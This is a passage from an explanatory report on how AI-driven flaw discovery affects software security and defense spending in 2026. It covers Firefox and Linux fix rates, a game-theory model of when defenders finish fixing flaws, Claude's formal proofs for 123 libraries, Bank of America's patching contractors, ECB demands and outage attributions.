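| Firefox 159, two weeks to October 27, 2026 | 167 | 84 |

Six months after the clean-up, Mozilla was still fixing flaws at more than ten times the 2025 rate. The actual rate may be higher, because the last row leaves out any smaller updates in those two weeks. But the number of fixes depends on how hard people search as well as how many flaws remain. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) also cautions that CVE counts alone are a poor measure of security. A better test would be to run the same model with the same budget on each new version. If it found fewer flaws each time, at least the flaws that model can detect would be running out.

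OpenAI reported 41 of the 167 flaws, all of high severity. By then Mozilla had been searching with Anthropic's models for months, so either those searches had missed the flaws or programmers had added them since.

### When the search is certain to end

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, by Subhabrata Majumdar and Rajlakshmi Chavan, shows when a defender can expect to finish. It covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a safeguard, but its mathematics also applies to flaws in a kernel or a browser if they meet its conditions.

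Suppose a program has N flaws and nobody adds any more. In each round of testing, every remaining flaw has at least a chance ε of discovery. The defender fixes each discovered flaw before the next round, and no fix ever comes undone. A given flaw then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t, and the chance that any of the N flaws survives is at most

N × (1 − ε)^t

This shrinks toward zero, so the defender is certain to finish eventually. To be finished with a probability of at least 1 − d takes about

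ln(N / d) / ε

rounds. With 10,000 flaws, a 1% chance of discovery per round and d = 1%, N / d is one million. Its natural logarithm is 13.8, so 1,382 rounds are enough. At one round per day, that is almost four years.

Most of that time goes into the last few flaws. If each has a 1% chance of discovery per round, about half are gone after 69 rounds and 99% after 459. The last hundred, any one of which is enough for an attacker, take up to 900 more rounds.

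Doubling the number of flaws would add only 69 rounds, but halving ε would double the total to 2,764. Since ε is a minimum, the hardest flaw to find determines how many rounds the guarantee requires.

If the defender's tools can't recognize some kind of flaw at all, ε is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. OpenAI expects this problem to fade. It believes the leading models will probably be able to find any flaw in a program within a few years, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*.

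Anthropic's tests suggest that the models are getting closer. Its researchers took 21 known flaws in which a program breaks one of its own rules, and gave nine models the source code from before the fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models might have remembered flaws from their training data, but of the nine flaws that no model could recall, the same three models still found zero, one and five. The tests also turned up 316 other flaws, including 127 that maintainers had neither known about nor fixed, Help Net Security reports.

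When a search stops turning up flaws, the program may have none left, or the model may have reached its limit. If the model has reached its limit, a better one will find more flaws, both for defenders and for any attacker who gets access to it.

### When the program keeps growing

Linux and Firefox change every week. For an attack surface that keeps growing, Majumdar and Chavan prove only that each flaw is eventually fixed, provided it always has some minimum chance of discovery. There may never be a moment when no flaw is open.

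Suppose programmers add one flaw per round on average and each flaw has a 1% chance of discovery per round. A flaw then lasts about 100 rounds, so about 100 are open at any time. In general, the number of open flaws settles at

new flaws per round / chance of discovery per round

If the chance of discovery rises to 10%, the number of open flaws falls to ten. Getting close to zero is much harder. If flaws appear at random and the defender wants a 95% chance that none is open at a given moment, the ratio has to be about 0.05. With a 1% chance of discovery, programmers could then add only one flaw every 1,950 rounds.

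AI affects both parts of the ratio. If it helps programmers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the number of open flaws doubles. If it also doubles the chance of discovery, the number returns to its original level. For Linux, nobody can easily check which effect is larger. Only about 10% of the changes in version 7.3 were labeled as AI-assisted, and the maintainers dropped the label in October.

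AI review can also stop flaws before they enter a program. Linux Stans reports that Sashiko, a review system from Google, has completed about 191,000 reviews of kernel patches. People still have to deal with the results. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of one batch of 648 changes were low-priority fixes and cleanups driven by AI, and said the team was overwhelmed.

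Patches can add flaws too. Kundu reports in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* that Torvalds complained in May about trivial fixes arriving late in the testing period, because even a small change might cause a new problem. The effect on the total is small, though. If one patch in 20 adds a new flaw, a program with 10,000 flaws needs 10,526 patches. Patches alone could keep the supply of flaws from running out only if each added at least one new flaw on average. Failed patches also take time. If one in ten fails without doing other harm, the 1,382 rounds become about 1,535.

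Clearer code makes old flaws easier to find. In October, Torvalds used an AI model to break up some hard-to-follow kernel code. Tests on the new version confirmed a reported flaw and found three more, all dating from 2013, according to Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable*.

### Closing entry points for good

Deleting code removes all its flaws, including those nobody has found. Drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular devices, are natural candidates for deletion when the hardware is old and few people still use it, but those few may object. In September 2025, Torvalds announced the return of a deleted driver for DLink/Sundance network cards, with about 2,000 lines of code (*Linux 6.17-rc5*, 2025).

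That is only 0.005% of the kernel. Deleting an unused driver spares maintainers the reports about it, but does little to protect a machine that never loads it. Cutting ordinary users' access to some of the 7% that OpenAI searched would probably improve security more per line of code.

Developers can also change a design to block a whole family of attacks. In Firefox, web pages run inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage from a break-in. Researchers had found several ways to escape it by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla made the prototypes in the browser's privileged part unchangeable by default, rather than fixing each escape separately. When Mozilla later used AI tools to search for escapes, the logs showed many attempts of this kind, which the new design blocked.

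A calculation in Majumdar and Chavan's paper shows how much such a change can shorten the search. Suppose 10,000 flaws fall into 100 families of 100, and each round examines one of the 10,000 at random, whether or not it is already fixed. Finding all the flaws takes about 97,900 rounds on average if each fix removes one flaw, but only about 519 if each fix removes the whole family. Real families are less regular, and one that the search rarely reaches can remain unfixed for a long time.

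### Proofs for 123 libraries

Search can miss the one input that breaks a program, whereas a mathematical proof covers every input within its stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

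The project began with existing test programs that feed a library many inputs and check whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that no allowed input causes a crash, and wrote a proof of it. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. When Claude found a flaw, it repaired the code and proved the new version. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, in Russian, lists a flaw in the widely used library libexpat and another that appears only when an image decoder receives about 64 MB of data and has more than 2 GB of memory. Ordinary tests had missed such flaws for years.

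The guarantees cover only 239 test programs and inputs under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor and apply only to programs that do one thing at a time. Most phones and office computers use other processors, so they run different machine code from what Claude checked. A new version of a library needs a new proof, though Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to lower the cost.

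Above all, a program can be insecure without crashing. The dental practice's booking website was running normally when it showed a visitor another patient's records. To rule that out, someone would have to state who may see which records, and then prove that the website enforces that rule.

Stating the rule also helps in an ordinary search for flaws. In Anthropic's test with 21 known flaws, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule the program was supposed to follow. Developers could therefore make flaws easier to find by writing down what their code must never do, long before they can prove that the code complies.

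### Making the search not worthwhile

A defender who can't remove every flaw might still make looking for them unprofitable. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan describe a race to find a single flaw. The defender finds and removes it at a rate m. If the attacker gets there first, the defender ends the break-in at a rate μ. The attacker earns v per unit of time inside, finds flaws at a rate r per unit of effort, and pays c for each unit. Attacking stops being worthwhile when

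m × μ ≥ v × r / c

In the paper's main example, the right side is 4. If m and μ are both 1, the attacker breaks in 50% of the time. Doubling m cuts that to 29%, and doubling both rates ends the attacks. If AI makes attacks ten times cheaper, the right side rises to 40, but the defender can still deter attacks by raising both rates to about 3.2 times the levels that were enough before.

In the example, deterrence is the best choice if raising m by 1 costs no more than 1, or if raising μ by 1 costs no more than 0.25. If attacks cost half as much, those limits fall to 0.5 and about 0.06. So when attacks are cheaper, deterrence requires more protection, and that protection must cost less per unit for deterrence to be worthwhile.

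When deterrence is too expensive, faster repair can still limit the damage. In another example, attacks cost an eighth of the original price, and the defender does best by spending all the extra money on ending break-ins sooner. The defender's total cost, including losses, is then 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can pay only for finding flaws. These numbers are illustrative and depend on the harm growing with every hour the attacker stays. That is true of a hijacked server that sends spam, but not of a quick theft of patient records. The dental practice could prevent such a theft only by finding the flaw first or taking the records off the internet.

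## Bank of America's repair bill: is defense spending rising, and will it keep rising?

Few companies have said what it costs to fix the flaws that AI finds. Bank of America gave one of the first detailed accounts on October 14, 2026, when its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank had taken on 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with patching. He said they joined the 3,000 people the bank already had "in that area" and were still there. According to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*, the contractors were working on both the bank's own programs and software from its suppliers.

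Moynihan told analysts the same day that the bank had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter. That sum covers both software repair and work on the bank's anti-money-laundering controls, over which regulators had just fined it $1.2 billion. The bank didn't split the figure, so the cost of the repairs alone is unknown, but TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* attributes more than $100 million to the flaws.

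As a rough estimate, if each contractor works 500 hours a quarter at $100 an hour, together they cost $50 million a quarter, or $200 million a year. At $200 an hour, they cost twice as much. In July, Moynihan put the bank's cybersecurity spending at over $1 billion a year, according to a summary of the interview, *BofA's Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026). The contractors would therefore increase that spending by up to 20% at the lower rate and up to 40% at the higher one. That is a large increase for a security department, but the contractors would cost only 1.5 to 3% of the bank's total technology budget, which Newsmax's *BofA* (2025) reports as $13 billion.

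The contractors may also be new entry points. In Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says an attacker could use a list of a bank's unpatched flaws to decide where to strike. He adds that 1,000 outsiders may now be able to see parts of that list. Krell would want to know who checks the contractors' access and what happens to it when they leave.

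### Will the cost pass?

Moynihan expects the patching work to ease. "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much," he told CNBC. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, compares this view to an Easter egg hunt that ends when all the eggs are in the basket. He told Global Security Mag that the work never ends because software keeps changing and new flaws keep appearing.

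They could both be right, because a bank has to clear a backlog of old flaws and also keep up with new ones. Suppose the backlog is 100,000 fixes and each of the 1,000 contractors completes two a week. If the regular staff can handle all the new flaws, the backlog is gone in 50 weeks and the contractors can leave. But if AI also adds 1,500 new flaws a week that the staff can't handle, the backlog shrinks by only 500 a week and lasts almost four years. Afterward, the bank still needs 750 of the contractors, so the cost falls, as Moynihan predicts, but by only a quarter.

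Bank of America has not said how many flaws it found or fixed, so outsiders can't tell which view is closer to the truth. Firefox gives some support to Strand's, because its rate of fixes was still more than ten times the 2025 level six months after the big clean-up. The contractors were still there after one or two quarters, which fits either view.

Bank of America expects its internal AI projects to save $300 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, so AI could still save the bank money overall even if security costs rise permanently.

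### Other banks and the European deadline

JPMorgan Chase has published less than Bank of America. According to TechRadar, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in a television interview that "hundreds of people" were working on the problem full time, but he gave no cost. The two banks may also count differently. For example, one could include a programmer who spends one day a week on patches, while the other leaves that person out.

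The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro zone's largest banks, is pushing them to do more against AI-enabled attacks. On July 7, 2026, it gave them until October 31 to submit their plans. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that the ECB wants banks to protect internet-facing systems first, fix flaws faster and replace aging technology. The ECB also postponed a separate survey to free up the banks' staff. The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve took a lighter approach.

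The October deadline was for plans, and the repairs will take longer. In November, the ECB's latest review found deficiencies in cybersecurity and other technology at 92% of lenders, and nearly three quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The ECB disagrees with Moynihan about how long the problem will last. *ECB calls significant institutions to draft an action plan* (2026), a summary of the letter by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that the ECB sees a long-term shift and suggests that banks may need to reconsider how much they invest in technology.

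### Did rushed patches cause the November outages?

A hurried repair can also break the system it was meant to protect. In November 2026, several large organizations had outages within a week, and US officials and security experts quickly suspected that patches for AI-found flaws were the cause. The table draws on the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) and Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026).

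| Organization | Its own or its department's explanation | Evidence that a security patch was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A defect in a network fix from the summer, combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | Weak: Microsoft did not say what the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A new router flooded the air traffic control network while a contractor was replacing copper lines | None in the official account |
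| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Second-hand: a senator's office blamed badly installed patches |
| Apple | An internal update | None: Apple did not describe the update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance | Direct: the director of national intelligence blamed a patch |

The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that organizations were patching flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that some systems had not come back up afterward. For the banks, Forlini cites a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, and a *Washington Sun* report that bank chiefs had told Congress the same thing. Hendrix and Faler saw signs of hurried patches in the aviation outage too, but the official account describes a hardware replacement.

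Clayton also told Congress that there was no indication the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). That doesn't rule out patching as a cause, because overworked teams at different organizations can make separate mistakes under the same pressure. But large systems fail in ordinary times too, and one bad week doesn't show that failures have become more common. Comparing monthly counts of outages and patches would provide better evidence.

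An earlier outage, at the internet company Cloudflare, is more firmly tied to security work. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare changed a security tool to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The change triggered a failure that affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to the company's own account, *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare had sent the change to data centers in hundreds of cities at once to get ahead of attackers. It now plans to release such changes in stages.

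The breach formula shows why the number of patches matters. If each patch has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, patching the 63 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November 2025 carries a 0.6% risk of at least one such outage. For the 1,235 flaws it fixed in November 2026, the risk is 12%. Testing that catches nine out of ten bad patches would cut the second figure to 1.2%. Real patches arrive in bundles, so they are not 1,235 independent chances of failure, but more changes still create more opportunities for a mistake.

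But testing takes time, and attackers can use the flaw until the patch is installed. Observer adds that the people who test patches often also have to replace old systems and deliver new AI projects, and that each project has a different boss who wants it done first. J.P. Morgan's *Patchmageddon* reports that in about 60% of breaches, a patch was already available. Waiting and installing an untested patch are therefore both risky, and a company can't avoid both risks without more staff or better automatic tests.

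### Security spending before Mythos

Gartner, the market research firm behind the estimate of close to $70 billion a year in *The Defender's Dilemma* (2015), put world spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024. In July 2025 it forecast $213 billion for 2025 and $240 billion for 2026. The 2026 forecast is more than three times the 2015 figure, or growth of about 12% a year. US consumer prices rose by roughly 40% over the same period, so the real increase is closer to two and a half times. Gartner has also changed its categories over the years, and it sells research to the companies that make and buy security products, which benefit from the impression that everyone is spending more.

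A survey of security chiefs by IANS Research and Artico Search found that security budgets grew by only 4% in 2025, after 8% in 2024, and that their share of technology budgets fell from 11.9% to 10.9%. IANS sells advice to security departments and Artico recruits their managers, so neither has an obvious reason to report a slowdown. The survey may differ from Gartner's figures partly because it covers a sample of companies, while Gartner estimates the whole market.

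Public budgets don't always rise either. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress to cut the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's budget from about $2.9 billion to about $2.4 billion. The request was a political decision about one agency and doesn't show that attacks had become less of a threat.

In 2021, Moynihan told CNBC that Bank of America spent more than $1 billion a year on cybersecurity, up from $300–400 million in 2010. Spending had roughly tripled in eleven years. The July 2026 figure is again "over $1 billion", so spending could have risen a lot since 2021 or hardly at all.

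These figures all predate the main wave of repairs. Gartner made its forecast nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Moynihan's July figure is for a whole year. They show that spending was already rising for other reasons, but not how much AI has added.

### What is driving the increase?

Defenders may spend more because they have more entry points, they have more to lose, regulators require it, security staff earn more, or attacks have become cheaper. A worldwide total doesn't show how much each cause contributes. For example, if the number of systems grew by 5% a year and wages by 4%, they would explain about 9 percentage points of the 12% annual growth in Gartner's series, leaving about 3 for the other three causes. Different assumptions about systems and wages would leave more for those causes, or nothing.

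The 1,000 contractors are easier to explain because the bank brought them in suddenly and for a stated purpose. The bank added people, so higher wages can't be the main reason. The contractors were patching software the bank already used, so new entry points can't be the main reason either. The ECB's letter came in July, after the hiring had begun, and the amount the bank stood to lose probably didn't change much in a few months. That leaves the new AI models, which is also Moynihan's explanation.

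The AI models found more flaws for the bank to fix, and they also made attackers more likely to find the same flaws. The bank could have worked through a longer list slowly, but the danger from attackers made the work urgent. Even in this case, we can't tell from the hiring how much each effect contributed to it.

Euro zone banks had a deadline from the ECB and British banks did not, but euro zone banks also had no access to Mythos when the deadline was set, according to CNA. If spending now grows at different rates in the two groups, either the deadline or the lack of access could be the reason, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of regulation. A better comparison would need banks with the same tools and different rules, and separate figures for staff numbers, pay and systems protected.

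### How much should a defender spend?

Rising spending is not necessarily excessive. The 37% ceiling that did not apply to the dental practices comes from a 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors of accounting at the University of Maryland. In the model, a breach costs L, and without further investment it happens with probability v. The expected loss is therefore v × L. If the defender invests z, the probability falls to S(z), and the best investment is the one that minimizes

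S(z) × L + z

Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of formula for S(z):

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β, where β is at least 1

S(z) = v^(αz + 1)

In both classes, α measures how much protection a dollar buys, and each additional dollar buys less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb proved that the ceiling, 1/e of the expected loss, holds for both.

Suppose a breach would cost a clinic $1 million and has a 40% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $400,000. In the first formula with β = 1 and α = 1/100,000, the first $100,000 of investment halves the risk.

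| Investment | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Investment plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | 27% | $267,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $150,000 | 16% | $160,000 | $310,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The best investment is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. A clinic that spends $300,000 is much safer but no better off financially than one that spends nothing. The 37% limit, about $147,000 here, is only a maximum.

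If Bank of America's $1 billion a year is no more than it should spend under the model, the same limit implies that it would expect to lose at least $2.7 billion a year without that spending.

Under the second formula, a higher risk does not always justify more spending. With the same α, investing $100,000 squares the probability of a breach, which cuts 40% to 16% but 90% only to 81%. The clinic should invest about $142,000 if the initial risk is 40% and $260,000 if it is 80%. At 90%, it should invest nothing, because even the first dollar reduces the expected loss by only 95 cents. If cheap probing raises the risk, the best budget rises and then falls to zero. The same happens in Clark and Konrad's contest, but for a different reason. Here it happens because the formula assumes that spending barely reduces the risk when a breach is almost certain.

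### When the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb assume that the clinic's spending can reduce the damage from attacks but not how often they come. A real attacker may give up once a target becomes unprofitable. If spending less than $200,000 leaves the clinic's risk unchanged, but spending $200,000 makes attackers go elsewhere, the clinic should spend the full $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $400,000, which is 50% of that loss. Gordon and Loeb's limit fails here because, as with the dental practices, the last dollars reduce the risk most.

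The same thing happens in Böhme and Moore's example when the defender knows all the attack costs. Full protection there costs 66% of the loss it prevents. A defender who capped spending at 37% of that loss could afford only seven of the eleven defenses, for $9,100 per round, and would still lose the full $25,000.
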